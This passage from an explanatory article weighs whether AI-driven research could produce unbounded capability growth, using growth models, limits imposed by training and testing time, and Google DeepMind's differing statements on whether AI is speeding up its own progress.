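| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 8 | 3 | 42 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 16 | 4 | 1,806 |
| 5 | 3.875 | 32 | 5 | 3,263,442 |

With one-year rounds, capability grows faster than any exponential but is finite on every date, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. A continuous version of the same rule, Ȧ = A², would reach infinity after one year, when the version with rounds has only reached 2.

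If rounds get shorter too slowly, only a finite number can fit into any fixed period. For example, if they take one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit. Even so, more than 12,000 rounds would fit into the first ten years.

Ord thinks companies are very unlikely to bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Training a leading model has typically taken months. Eth and Davidson suggest that better algorithms could shorten this. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of three to cut a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model. If every generation did the same, all the training runs together would take about 90 days. Eventually, though, some step would take a minimum time that nobody could reduce. If each new system were then better than the last by a constant percentage,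 growth would become exponential, at a rate limited by that minimum time.

Generation time includes training and testing as well as search. Suppose a company spends two months of each round searching for improvements, three months training and one month testing. If search becomes ten times cheaper, the company can do the same search in six days, but the round still takes more than four months. It could instead keep searching for two months and try ten times as many ideas, which would produce a better system without shortening the round. Even if search took no time, each round would still take four months, so cheaper search can't produce infinite growth in finite time unless training and testing also keep getting shorter.

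A company can also shorten a round by running experiments that don't depend on one another's results side by side on more chips, though this doesn't reduce the total computing the search needs. The experiments in TasteVal run one after another on a single chip, so the reduction in computing it measures is also a reduction in time. A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the computing time on the same hardware.

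Faster research would matter even if growth never approached infinity. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before. Ord also warns that no measurement over a limited period can show whether growth will become infinite, because that depends on how the process behaves at levels nobody has reached. If Cunningham and colleagues' condition held today, it would show only that progress was accelerating now.

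### Google DeepMind's two accounts of its own pace

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment. According to the company's documentation, as quoted by the forecasting site FutureSearch, Argon did not reach the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research.

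Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026).

AI could be a major factor in every gain without any visible acceleration. If improvements are getting harder to find, a company might need more and more help from AI just to keep its index rising at the same rate. The steady rate could also have a simpler explanation, which is that AI writes the code but people and experiments still set the pace. To tell these explanations apart, Google DeepMind would have to publish how much human time and computing each improvement took before and after its researchers began to rely on AI.
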